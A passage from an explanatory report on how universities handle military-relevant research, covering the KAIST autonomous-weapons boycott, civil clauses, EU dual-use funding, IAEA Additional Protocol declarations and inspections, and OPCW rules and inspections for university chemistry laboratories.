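Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wrote to KAIST and, by his account, got no assurance. On April 4 he published a letter signed by more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They did not ask KAIST to close the centre or stop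 working with Hanwha.

KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied at once that the university did not intend to develop such weapons and would do no research "counter to human dignity". He said the centre would work on command and decision systems, navigation for large unmanned submarines, pilot training, and recognising and tracking objects. Walsh called off the boycott on April 9, five days after announcing it. Governments began a week of talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva the same day.

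The boycott asked only for a promise from KAIST's president, and it got one. Nobody defined "meaningful human control", and KAIST did not agree to publish the centre's contracts, admit visitors or report on its projects. Someone could also build an autonomous weapon from the technologies on Shin's list. If KAIST wrote object-tracking software and Hanwha later connected it to a gun, the university would have kept its promise and the signatories might never find out.

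Still, the letter had more force than a German civil clause usually does, because an AI department depends on visitors, joint papers and invitations, and the signatories could withdraw all of them in a day. But they had this power only while they were paying attention. KAIST went on working with the Hanwha group, and in 2021 the two set up a space research centre with 10 billion won of the company's money. Its work began with links between satellites, which both civilian networks and armies can use. The centre broke no promise KAIST had made, and no comparable protest followed.

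The dispute may have ended quickly because KAIST gave way to avoid isolation, or because it had never planned such weapons. If it had never planned them, its assurance required no change of plans and the boycott was based on a newspaper's phrase. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Academic freedom on both sides

Both camps say they are defending academic freedom. The Science Council worried about a government that steers research through its money and may later want secrecy. 世界日報 complains about pressure from fellow scientists, and holds that each university and researcher should decide. A country can face both threats at once. Bremen states a common position and lets each researcher depart from it, which respects individual freedom but leaves a clause that binds no one. Bavaria protects the professor who wants to do defence work by preventing the senate from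 taking a position against it. Its rule would be easier to defend as a freedom if Bavaria did not also expect universities to cooperate.

The argument from national defence has become much stronger since 2022. Universities that refuse military work still rely on armed forces that somebody has to equip, and other countries' scientists will do the research anyway. The University of Klagenfurt in Austria, which builds drones mainly for tasks such as inspecting power lines and finding people after disasters, tells YERUN that the new security situation makes defence research necessary. Defenders of refusal answer that other institutions can do this research. Germany has its Fraunhofer institutes and two universities run by the armed forces. Japan, as 오 notes, has no national institute for long-term defence science. I therefore expect the same civil clause to limit defence research more in Japan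 than in Germany, a difference neither side usually mentions.

Military research is also hard to tell apart from civilian research. Almost any civilian funder could have paid for several of the projects that the Japanese fund chose in 2025. Tohoku University won funding for the theory of programming languages that protect secret data, and Kyushu University for mapping objects on the sea floor in three dimensions. The Institute of Science Tokyo is copying the surface of cicada wings, which kills bacteria. The Kyoto Institute of Technology will scan the brains of actors and of people with dissociative identity disorder to learn how a person's sense of self holds together.

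A rule about sponsors is easy to apply, because the sponsor's name is on the contract. It would stop the cicada project but allow a civilian grant whose results an army uses ten years later, a risk the council acknowledged in 2017. A rule about eventual military use would address that risk directly, but no university can apply it, because it can't predict how its results will be used. In practice, universities therefore mostly refuse particular sponsors. This expresses what a university stands for and keeps it from depending on a defence ministry, but does little to keep its discoveries out of weapons.

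### Opening European research funds

The European Union has long used its own version of the sponsor rule. Its main research programme, Horizon Europe (2021 to 2027), funds work "with an exclusive focus on civil applications". Military projects go to the separate European Defence Fund, which has nearly €7.3 billion for the same years. The Brussels Times' *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls* reported 612 proposals, 49% more than the year before, for about €1 billion in funding.

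In January 2024 the European Commission published three options. It could keep its civilian and defence research programmes separate but make it easier to carry results from one to the other, drop the civilian restriction in parts of the next programme, or create a new fund for dual-use research. The European University Association, among others, preferred the first. University leaders feared that a mixed programme would bring security rules into ordinary projects, make it harder to include partners outside the EU and take money from civilian science if the total budget didn't grow.

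The European Commission nevertheless moved towards mixing civilian and military research. In April 2025 it proposed letting the European Innovation Council, which backs start-ups, invest in dual-use and defence technology. In July 2025 it proposed a €175 billion research programme for 2028 to 2034 that would no longer be exclusively civilian. At a meeting of YERUN's members in Kongsberg, Norway, in March 2026, Commission representatives described the approach as "dual-use by design".

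The universities at that meeting had no common position. They reported that their approaches depended on national circumstances and values. They also reported that dual-use research often falls in a "grey zone", where civilian work may move towards defence and the risks can't always be identified at the start. They asked for clearer EU guidance and set up a working group. Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, Poland, which works with the Military University of Technology in Warsaw, sees large research facilities as strategic assets.

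The University of Antwerp accepts defence money, partners and customers, but it requires every defence-related project to have clear potential for civilian or societal use, and an ethics committee evaluates each one. Bremen's civil clause instead counts a military purpose against a project, and it lacks a comparable decision-maker. Because so much research has some civilian use, few proposals are likely to fail Antwerp's test, and the rule may exclude little beyond weapons themselves.

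A dual-use EU research programme would make civil clauses harder for universities to apply. At present a researcher in Bremen can apply to Horizon Europe knowing that it excludes military aims. If the Commission's proposal becomes law, she will have to judge each call herself, and her university will have to decide whether an EU grant still counts as civilian funding.

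## University research under nuclear safeguards

A university that refuses every military contract may still do research that nuclear inspectors need to know about, such as the chemistry of recovering plutonium from used fuel. Until the 1990s, the IAEA mostly tracked nuclear material. A laboratory that held no uranium, plutonium or thorium had nothing to report, whatever its scientists were working on.

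The weakness of this approach became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been developing nuclear weapons in secret while its safeguards agreement was in force. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited regularly. *IAEA safeguards additional protocol*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), explains that the older system was based on the assumption that most states could not afford nuclear plants separate from their declared ones, and that outsiders would easily notice any state that tried to build them.

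In May 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997), a standard text for Additional Protocols. A state that accepts an Additional Protocol must declare more about its nuclear work, including some research that uses no nuclear material.

### Why research without nuclear material counts

Engineers can develop some of the most sensitive equipment to an advanced level without any uranium or plutonium. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) gives as examples centrifuges that enrich uranium and columns that separate plutonium from used fuel. Inspectors who waited for nuclear material to arrive would learn of such a project only when much of the engineering was done. Earlier notice lets the IAEA compare a country's research with its declared plants, its imports and the traces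 inspectors collect.

Three articles of the protocol deal with research:

| Article | What the state declares | Strength of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.a.(i) | Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material that the state funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that others do on its behalf, at home or abroad | The state must declare it |
| 2.a.(x) | General plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years, including research, once the authorities have approved them | The state must declare them |
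| 2.b.(i) | Research without nuclear material in which the state has no part, but only on enrichment, reprocessing or certain radioactive waste | The state must make "every reasonable effort" |

Fuel-cycle research means developing a process or system in any of seven areas: uranium conversion (changing uranium from one chemical form to another), uranium enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, critical facilities (test assemblies that sustain a chain reaction), reprocessing of used fuel to recover plutonium and uranium, and processing of waste that contains plutonium or other weapon-usable material.

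The difference between state-funded and other work arose during the negotiations. The first draft asked states to describe all such research, as far as they knew of it. Germany objected that many independent bodies in industry and science planned and paid for nuclear research, and that most of it needed no registration or licence. Japan said that governments could not guarantee the accuracy of what private researchers told them. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), Germany and Belgium also wanted the duty to report to be subject to national law. IAEA staff replied that a state could then use its own laws to avoid its obligations under the protocol. Egypt and Slovakia proposed dropping the requirement to report research that did not involve nuclear material.

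As a solution, the chairman moved private research into a separate article with a weaker obligation. Mexico warned that the words "every reasonable effort" were vague enough to create loopholes. The United Kingdom and the chairman replied that the phrase meant a serious effort, but the protocol does not define it.

The source of a university's money can determine whether a state must declare a project to the IAEA. The 2004 guidelines include model forms for an invented country, Ruritania, where a university is writing software to simulate how reactor fuel burns. Ruritania declares the project because a government ministry is funding it along with a group of private utilities. If the utilities were the only funders and the state had no other part in the project, Ruritania would not have to, because reactor research is not on the shorter list of private research that must be declared.

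### Where basic research ends

The protocol excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research", as well as research on medical, agricultural and some other uses of radioactive materials, on health and environmental effects, and on improved maintenance. To decide whether research is basic, the IAEA suggests asking whether it would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application would help to develop any of the seven areas. If both answers are yes, the state should report the research. For example, measuring how fast a chemical reaction runs in order to design a reprocessing plant meets both criteria, while similar chemistry to recover a medical isotope doesn't meet the second.

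The research exclusion under nuclear safeguards is narrower than the American fundamental research exclusion, which also covers applied work meant for publication. A professor in the United States may therefore be able to publish a project's results without an export licence but still have to declare the project under safeguards.

Safety research is harder to classify. The IAEA wants states to report research on a system that cools a reactor after an accident, because safety is part of the design, but not research on a device that checks a reactor's pipes for wear, which counts as maintenance. It accepts that no guidance can settle every case and invites states to ask when they are unsure. Its model forms are not entirely clear either. Mining is not one of the seven areas, but the ten-year plan for the fictional state of Ruritania lists its university's research on extracting uranium by leaching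 it out of the ground.

A method can also start outside the rules and come under them later. Ruritania's university had developed a way of separating stable isotopes with lasers. It appears in the forms only as background to a government laboratory's study of whether the same method could enrich uranium. The purpose of the work had changed more than the physics. Researchers are usually the first to know about such a change, so the IAEA depends on them to recognise it and report it.

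### From the laboratory to Vienna

In Canada, research institutions that do fuel-cycle work must report the previous year's activities to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the national authority, by 1 March. The commission prepares its report for the IAEA the same month, before the Additional Protocol's 15 May deadline for all states' annual updates. Institutions must also report any uranium, thorium or plutonium they hold, apart from ores.

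The state's short entry to the International Atomic Energy Agency gives the project's title, address, purpose and progress, the state's connection with the project, and any foreign partner. It doesn't have to include data or unpublished results. A state reports a cancelled project one last time. If nothing has changed, the state still has to send a "null" declaration, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's summary of the rules.

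Under the joint protocol between the IAEA and European Union members without nuclear weapons, each government declares its own country's research, while Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, declares other things, such as uranium mines. Euratom's inspectors already keep track of nuclear material, but a national ministry is more likely to know which universities it has given grants.

A declaration deadline helps only if researchers know they have something to declare. In *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol* (2017), Kovacic, Cain and colleagues at three US national laboratories warn that a government may account carefully for the fuel in its research reactor but not know about a university laboratory that studies the fuel cycle. They advise officials to list the organisations that might do such work, choose sources and search terms,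 and decide who will search and how often. Officials should also record why they left a project out, in case they are asked about it years later.

The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) searches publications and patents every year, tracks patterns at each institution in a spreadsheet, and puts specific questions to researchers. Robertson, Bayer and Graham (2023), in *Nuclear Fuel Cycle-Related Research and Development Under the Additional Protocol*, describe differences in terminology as one of the obstacles to this work. A chemist who studies how molten salt corrodes steel, for example, might not think of this as reactor research. The searches also let ASNO warn researchers early that they will need a permit if they later want to buy nuclear material or export-controlled goods, so universities also benefit from answering.

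Searching publications involves a delay, since a paper may appear years after an experiment. It also misses work that a company keeps secret, unless the company applies for a patent. Canada's request could identify both kinds of project, if the researchers realise that the definition covers their work. Neither method is enough alone, and a government with few specialists may struggle to do both.

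### Narrower duties in nuclear-weapon states

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The IAEA does not check whether these states have weapons, so their universities matter mainly for the help they might give to weapons programmes in other countries. But during negotiations on the Additional Protocol, other countries complained that their industries would bear a burden that competitors in the weapon states escaped, and all five agreed to accept some of its measures.

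The United Kingdom's current protocol, signed in June 2018 ahead of leaving Euratom, covers only research that is "for or in co-operation with, or otherwise relevant to", a state without nuclear weapons (Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018)). A group in Manchester that develops reactor fuel with British partners usually has nothing to declare, but it probably has to declare the work if a German university joins the project.

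Britain's regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), collects these reports. ONR's *Guidelines for the preparation and submission of declarations pursuant to article 2* (2025) treats research council money as state funding, which brings in much of British universities' work. It also covers computer modelling and, unlike the standard article, projects that use nuclear material. The words "otherwise relevant to" are open to interpretation, since almost any published advance in reactor design is relevant to somebody abroad. ONR tells researchers to ask if they are in doubt. ONR's staff commit an offence if they disclose what researchers have told them, except in circumstances listed in the law.

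The United States signed its Additional Protocol in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009. Kovacic and colleagues explain that it has the same text as the IAEA's model, with an added right to exclude information of national security significance, and that the government has promised to declare all the civilian activities the protocol covers. Under these terms, an American university's work is more likely to be declared to the IAEA than a British university's, but the IAEA can't tell from a declaration what the government has left out.

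### Complementary access

Besides regularly inspecting nuclear material, the IAEA has a right under the protocol to visit other places, which it calls complementary access. The IAEA decides on these visits itself, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention has to be requested by another member state (DFAT). How easily inspectors can enter a university laboratory depends on where it is.

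Some universities have a research reactor or another declared nuclear site. The IAEA can ask to see any building on such a site, even without a particular suspicion, to check that nobody is hiding nuclear work there. It must give the state 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already there for another inspection. In exceptional cases, the two hours can be shortened.

Inspectors have less access to a laboratory elsewhere on campus. If the state has declared its research, they can visit only to resolve a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it. The IAEA must normally let the state explain first, and then give 24 hours' notice. It can also ask to take environmental samples at any other location, declared or not, which usually means wiping surfaces to pick up tiny particles. If the state can't arrange access to a declared laboratory or a place where the IAEA wants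 samples, it must try to satisfy the inspectors by other means.

The IAEA must give written notice of a visit and state its reasons. Inspectors come during working hours, and state officials may accompany them as long as they don't cause delay. The Additional Protocol forbids the IAEA to check states' declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so most of the university laboratories they list will probably never receive a visit.

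A state can ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors see, to keep weapons-relevant knowledge from spreading, to meet safety or security rules, or to protect commercially sensitive information. In the Ruritanian forms, a private machine-tool factory would cover some of its equipment before inspectors arrived. But the arrangements must still let inspectors do the work needed to give credible assurance that no undeclared nuclear activity is going on. The permitted reasons do not include an academic's wish to keep an unpublished result from rivals, although the IAEA has a general duty to protect confidential information.

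Within 60 days of visiting a university, the IAEA tells the state what its inspectors did. It also gives the state the result of any query within 30 days of reaching that result. It doesn't report to the university, which has to rely on its government to pass the result on.

### An example: reprocessing chemistry without plutonium

Suppose chemists at a public university are looking for a better solvent for reprocessing used reactor fuel. They have no permission to handle plutonium, so they use cerium, a non-radioactive metal that behaves like plutonium in some reactions. They dissolve the cerium in acid, mix in the solvent and measure how much of the metal moves into the solvent.

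Using cerium as a stand-in for nuclear material doesn't exempt the chemists' work from declaration. Article 2.a.(i) covers research done without nuclear material, and ONR's guidance expressly includes work with materials that simulate it. Reprocessing is one of the seven areas covered, so whether the state must declare the project depends on its purpose. The state must declare it if the chemists hope to design a solvent that a plant could use, because that has a direct application in reprocessing, but not if they only want to understand why the solvent binds cerium, which is basic research.

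A basic chemistry project and one aimed at reprocessing might use the same flasks and produce the same measurements. The grant proposal will often be the best evidence of which kind a project is, because chemists who have promised their funder cheaper reprocessing can't easily tell the national authority that they have no application in mind. A Dutch court used similar reasoning about the practical aim of Fouchier's bird flu research.

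If the aim is a usable solvent, the chemists or their university report the project to the national authority, and the government includes it in its declaration to the IAEA. If a public research council is paying, the entry belongs under Article 2.a.(i). If a company is paying and the state has no part in the work, it belongs under Article 2.b.(i), where the IAEA puts a similar design study in its model forms. The IAEA should learn of the project in either case, but in the second the government has promised only a reasonable effort to find out about it.

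The declaration rules also differ by country. In Canada or Australia the project is declarable whoever the partners are. In the United Kingdom it is declarable only if it has a link to a state without nuclear weapons, and in the United States the government could leave it out of its declaration on national security grounds. If the chemists later replace cerium with uranium, the ordinary safeguards agreement also applies, and the government of a state without nuclear weapons has to account for the uranium.

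Inspectors would need a reason to visit a laboratory that is not on a nuclear site. For example, a research group might publish results for plutonium when the declaration mentions only cerium. The IAEA would first ask the government, which might explain that a partner laboratory abroad did those measurements. If the answer didn't settle the matter, inspectors could arrive a day later, look around, take wipe samples from the benches, use radiation detectors and examine relevant production and shipping records.

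The wipes would probably be the most useful evidence, because work with cerium leaves no plutonium behind. They could also be misleading if an earlier occupant of the building had worked with uranium, so the IAEA encourages states to describe what old university buildings once held. The government could arrange to cover a company's equipment, as long as this didn't prevent the necessary sampling. The protocol's list of activities for such a visit doesn't mention laboratory notebooks, computer files or interviews, although a state may offer more than it requires.

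### Egypt, South Korea and Iran

IAEA analysts check declarations against scientific papers, patents, news reports and trade records. In the best-documented case, in 2004, the IAEA found papers by current and former staff of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority that pointed to unreported nuclear experiments. Its director general described the findings to the governing board in February 2005.

Egypt acknowledged that it had irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium in its research reactors and dissolved some of them, and that it held other nuclear material it had not declared. It said it had interpreted its obligations differently. The IAEA found that the material and buildings it had seen were consistent with Egypt's account, but called the repeated failures to report a matter of concern. The questions had come from papers, and inspectors needed visits, records and samples to answer them.

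The Egyptian researchers worked for a state body, not a university. Their experiments used nuclear material, so Egypt should have reported them under its older safeguards agreement. Egypt has not accepted an Additional Protocol, and in the 1996 negotiations it was one of the two countries that wanted the protocol to exclude research without nuclear material.

South Korea's case also involved a state body, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in Daejeon. The country's protocol came into force in February 2004. That August, while making its first declaration, the government told the IAEA that scientists at the institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had made about 200 milligrams, some of it enriched to 77%, far beyond what power reactors need. The government also disclosed that scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s.

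The South Korean government said that a small group of scientists had done the enrichment on their own initiative. The IAEA called the failure to report a matter of serious concern, although the amounts were small and it saw no sign that the experiments had continued. The case is good evidence that the protocol makes governments question their own laboratories, but weaker evidence that they would voluntarily report what they found, because South Korea had already refused inspectors' requests to visit the institute's laser laboratories.

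In Iran, universities themselves came under suspicion. In January 2006, inspectors took samples from vacuum equipment at a technical university in Tehran and found a few particles of natural and highly enriched uranium. They also asked about purchases by the former head of the Physics Research Centre, an organisation with military links, who had taught at a university. Some of the purchases could have been useful for enrichment. Iran answered that the purchases were for university teaching and research, and that the vacuum equipment had picked up the particles through contact with imported centrifuge parts.

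In February 2008 the IAEA concluded that these explanations did not conflict with its own evidence, and it stopped treating the contamination as an open question. This did not prove that the university had no part in enrichment. Physics departments commonly use vacuum pumps, which are also useful for centrifuges, so a purchase order can't show which use the buyer intended.

Iran's universities came up again in wider suspicions about weapons research. In its final assessment of December 2015, the IAEA noted similarities between papers published by Iranian researchers and computer studies of nuclear explosions that other governments had given the agency. It judged that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued until 2009. The European Union imposed sanctions on Sharif University of Technology in 2012.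 A court annulled them in 2014, but the EU reimposed them a few months later. Such sanctions affect a whole university, including departments unconnected to nuclear research.

### What inspectors can miss

In these cases, declarations were incomplete for different reasons. South Korea said it had not known about its scientists' enrichment work, Egypt said it had misunderstood the rules, and inspectors suspected Iran of concealment. An incomplete declaration looks the same to the IAEA in all three situations.

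Reading the literature gives the IAEA information that governments don't control, but it works best in countries whose scientists publish freely. An open university therefore attracts more questions than a secret military laboratory, which may be more dangerous. A halt in publication can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and guessed that the work had become secret. But an analyst can notice such a halt only if a group has published regularly.

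The definition of fuel-cycle research also has a gap. Its seven areas cover making nuclear material but not turning it into a weapon, so a university need not report a computer model of an imploding metal sphere as fuel-cycle research. Widening the definition would bring in much of the ordinary physics of explosives, shock waves and neutrons, and few governments would be willing to collect so much information from their universities. Governments applying similar methods to AI research would also have to decide which work to define as sensitive.

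### What universities supply to the IAEA

Universities also help the IAEA check other people's work. The University of Western Australia belongs to the network of laboratories that analyse inspectors' samples. Microscopy Australia's *IAEA visit our UWA facility* describes its facility as the only one in the network based at a university. Staff there search for uranium particles too small to see, then fire a beam of ions at them and measure the atoms that come off. The proportions of uranium isotopes show whether somebody has enriched the uranium. A state would need to explain even a single highly enriched particle from a building where it says it handles only natural uranium.

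The facility analysed 22 samples for the IAEA in the year to June 2021, several of them with high priority, according to ASNO's *Output 1.4*, part of the office's annual report. ANSTO, Australia's state nuclear research organisation, belongs to the same network but had to suspend its routine analysis because of background contamination. It had to pass a new set of test samples before it could return.

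The IAEA also uses social scientists. A consultant from the University of Sydney's Department of Government and International Relations mapped trade networks in East and Southeast Asia from public statistics to help the IAEA spot shipments of goods with nuclear uses. In 2023–24 ASNO started a research programme called VERIFY. *ASNO's VERIFY program* (Lane and Brims, 2025) gives its aims as developing new inspection techniques and a new generation of safeguards specialists.

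Teaching is universities' newest contribution. Six institutions, in Egypt, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Argentina, Jamaica and South Africa, now offer postgraduate courses in nuclear law with the IAEA's support (Nuclear News' *International universities launch nuclear law courses* (2025)). The IAEA signed agreements with them in 2022 and has trained teachers and supplied materials so that the institutions can eventually run the courses on their own. The University of Buenos Aires started first, in May 2024, and the others followed by the end of October 2025. The Brazilian institution is a state institute that belongs to the country's nuclear energy commission. The courses mainly train lawyers, regulators and engineers, so a chemist working with cerium is more likely to hear about the protocol from a national authority, provided the authority knows about the project.

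## University laboratories under the Chemical Weapons Convention

A government may have to tell the IAEA about research on recovering plutonium even if the laboratory holds none. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires much less of small laboratories. A university group can make almost 100 grams of a nerve agent each year for medical research, and its government doesn't have to declare it to the OPCW. Most university chemists therefore never meet an international inspector, and national governments do nearly all the checking.

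### The three schedules

The convention, in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it appears in the convention's three schedules. The schedules determine what governments declare and which sites the OPCW inspects. They rank chemicals by their usefulness as weapons and by how much industry needs them. A chemical can belong in Schedule 3, for example, if industry may make it "in large commercial quantities" for permitted purposes (OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*).

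The inspection thresholds in the table come from the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for industry. Governments must also declare some sites below these thresholds.

| Category | What it covers | Sites open to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemical weapons with little or no other use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX | Any declared production facility |
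| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use | Those handling more than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Former weapons and ingredients that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | Those making more than 200 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Unlisted products of plants that could also make toxic chemicals | Those making more than 200 tonnes a year |

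University chemists usually work with grams or milligrams, so the limits for Schedules 2 and 3 rarely affect them. Schedule 1 is different because some of its chemicals are used in medicine and research. Doctors treat a skin lymphoma with one of the nitrogen mustards. Laboratories use saxitoxin, a poison that builds up in shellfish and blocks nerve signals, to study nerves and test seafood.

### The 100-gram exemption

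A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It must normally make them at a single small-scale facility that the OPCW inspects. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows three exceptions:

- A facility may make between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. The government must approve and declare it, and the OPCW inspects it.
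- One other facility in the country may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, under the same controls.
- Laboratories may make less than 100 grams a year each for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. They "shall not be subject to any obligation relating to declaration and verification" under the relevant sections.

The exemption depends on purpose as well as weight. A university that makes ten grams of nerve agent to test a mask filter can't use it, but one that makes 90 grams to study how the agent damages nerves can. Chemists could reasonably describe research on an antidote as either medical or protective. This part of the treaty also doesn't specify whether two laboratories on one campus count as one facility, which matters if each makes 60 grams.

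The annex gives no reason for the exemption, but there are practical arguments for it. Small syntheses are scattered across many hospitals, companies and universities, and inspecting them all would take staff away from sites that could supply an army. The OPCW has few inspectors to spare. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), they carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, 11 of them at Schedule 1 facilities. The Director-General warned that travel costs and poor security might prevent some of the 210 inspections planned for 2026.

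These arguments apply better to armies than to terrorists or assassins, who need much less of an agent. A hundred grams of VX contains thousands of lethal doses, though spreading it effectively would be difficult. In 1995 the sect Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo subway, and its chief chemist had trained at the University of Tsukuba. The sect made the sarin on its own premises, so inspecting universities would not have prevented the attack. But it showed that a group without an army's resources could use a nerve agent.

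The exemption doesn't cover shipments to other countries. If a laboratory sends a few milligrams of ricin to a colleague abroad, both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days in advance and declare the transfer the following year. The recipient can't pass the chemical on to a third country. For medical or diagnostic shipments of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, the governments can notify the OPCW on the day of the transfer. Members may not send Schedule 1 chemicals to countries outside the treaty, which include Israel and Egypt.

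### Permits in Australia and the United Kingdom

National law can cover laboratories that the treaty exempts. In Australia, the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994 requires permits for work with Schedule 1 chemicals even in amounts below 100 grams. ASNO, the office that searches publications for nuclear research, also issues these permits. According to its *Annual Report 2023–24*, ASNO regulated about 300 permit holders that year, but the figure combines nuclear and chemical permits and doesn't show how many are university chemistry laboratories.

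The United Kingdom's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it an offence to produce, possess or use a Schedule 1 chemical for permitted purposes without a licence. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero is the national authority. The OPCW carries out about ten inspections a year at British sites of all kinds, and returns to Schedule 1 sites every two or three years on average.

A licence lets officials ask, before work begins, why a university wants a dangerous chemical, how much it needs and who will handle it. OPCW inspectors, by contrast, mainly check what a facility has already done. But officials hear only from researchers who know they need a licence. Like committee approvals, licences do little to reassure other countries, because the exemption frees governments from declaring these laboratories to the OPCW.

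### An inspection, step by step

If a British university has been making 60 grams of a nitrogen mustard a year for cancer research and wants to make 300 grams, the government must first approve the facility. It must then send the OPCW the facility's location and a detailed technical description at least 180 days before the larger-scale work begins. It must also agree inspection procedures with the OPCW.

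After that, the government declares each year how much the university made, used and stored, and how much it expects to make the following year. A researcher on a three-year grant could lose half a year to this process, which is a good reason to stay below 100 grams.

The OPCW must give the government at least 24 hours' notice before inspectors land for a Schedule 1 inspection. The national authority phones the university immediately. Usually two to four inspectors arrive. British officials meet them at the airport and check their instructions and sealed equipment, with help from a technical adviser from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The inspectors must reach the site within 12 hours of landing.

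University staff then have up to three hours to explain the site, the work and the safety rules. The inspectors get a lockable room, which they seal whenever they leave it. They may tour the site before agreeing a plan for the inspection.

Inspectors can visit laboratories, stores, waste treatment areas and first-aid rooms, and ask staff about their work. The medicines in a first-aid room may show which poisons the staff expect to encounter. Inspectors don't operate equipment themselves, but they can ask to watch someone else use it.

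The inspectors also compare the declaration with the laboratory's records from the previous three years up to the day of the visit. If the group made 300 grams, used 240 in experiments and destroyed 30 as waste, the store should contain 30 grams. A shortfall may come from a weighing error or a missing entry, but inspectors need an explanation because someone could have taken the chemical. They must also judge whether the amount made was reasonable for the declared purpose and whether the facility made any Schedule 1 chemical it hadn't declared.

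Inspectors occasionally ask for samples, mostly at Schedule 2 sites. Site staff take them while the inspectors watch, and the inspectors prefer to analyse them on site or nearby. Samples are sent to one of the OPCW's designated laboratories only if there is no other option.

A Schedule 1 inspection has no time limit. Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors write a preliminary report, which the university and the national authority can check for mistakes and confidential details. Small errors, such as a wrong address, are common. The most serious finding is an "uncertainty", meaning the inspectors could not confirm the declaration because records were missing or staff had refused access. This finding casts doubt on the whole country's compliance, and the site's operator may face prosecution.

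As under nuclear safeguards, the university can use managed access to protect confidential work. Staff may cover unrelated equipment, remove papers, log off computers or let inspectors choose a few files from a larger set. Officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives before leaving. In Britain, disclosing information obtained under the act is also a crime, with limited exceptions. These protections would let a chemist hide an unpublished experiment unrelated to the declaration. However, the British guide warns that routinely restricting access will arouse suspicion and lead to more questions.

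### Challenge inspections

A group that makes less than 100 grams a year could still be doing so for a secret weapons programme. To investigate, another treaty member would have to request a challenge inspection, which can take place at any site in a member country, declared or not. Inspectors would give 12 hours' notice and could stay for up to 84 hours. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

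No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, although Britain and others have held practice exercises. A government might have to reveal its intelligence sources to justify the request. If inspectors found nothing, the accused country would claim that it had proved its innocence and might demand an inspection in return. The lack of requests therefore doesn't show that members have no suspicions.

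The OPCW's staff can't start a challenge inspection themselves, whereas the IAEA can initiate complementary access. In March 2026 the Director-General told the OPCW's Executive Council that he had no authority to act on his own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan and had received no sufficiently substantiated request.

Even a prompt challenge inspection of a university laboratory might come too late to find the chemical. Someone could destroy 50 grams in an afternoon, whereas a factory would struggle to hide tonnes of material and the equipment that made it. Inspectors at the laboratory would have to look for traces on surfaces or in waste, or for gaps in the records.

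### Universities that work for the OPCW

Some universities help the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) with verification. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), prepared for a student simulation of the organisation, designated laboratories analyse environmental and biomedical samples away from the inspection site. They must take regular proficiency tests to keep their status. VERIFIN in Helsinki is one of these laboratories.

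In a proficiency test, a laboratory receives samples without knowing what they contain. It normally has 15 days to identify any relevant chemicals and report the evidence. Missing a chemical lowers its grade, and reporting one that isn't there can make it fail. A false positive in a real case could lead one country to wrongly accuse another of using chemical weapons. To qualify, a laboratory needs at least two A grades and a B in three successive tests.

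In November 2025 and January 2026, OPCW teams collected 15 samples at three undeclared locations in Syria. An earlier sample from one of the locations had contained a chemical warfare agent, so a team took four more to clarify the result and sent them to designated laboratories. The OPCW doesn't usually name the laboratories that receive its samples. This protects the laboratories from pressure but also prevents a university from taking public credit for a particular finding.

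VERIFIN also hosted the OPCW's working group on chemical forensics in June 2025, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Fifth Meeting* (2025). Chemical forensics is the search for clues, such as impurities, to how and where a substance was made. The OPCW's laboratory trains researchers too. In January 2026 it received the first scientist on a six-month fellowship for African member states, who came to work on toxins from living organisms.

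Chemists from more than 20 countries drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines in 2015 to reach the many researchers who never deal with the OPCW. Under the guidelines, chemists should protect materials from theft and misuse, and teach others about the ways people could abuse chemistry. Professors and other supervisors have an extra duty to make sure the people they oversee don't use chemicals or equipment to cause harm.

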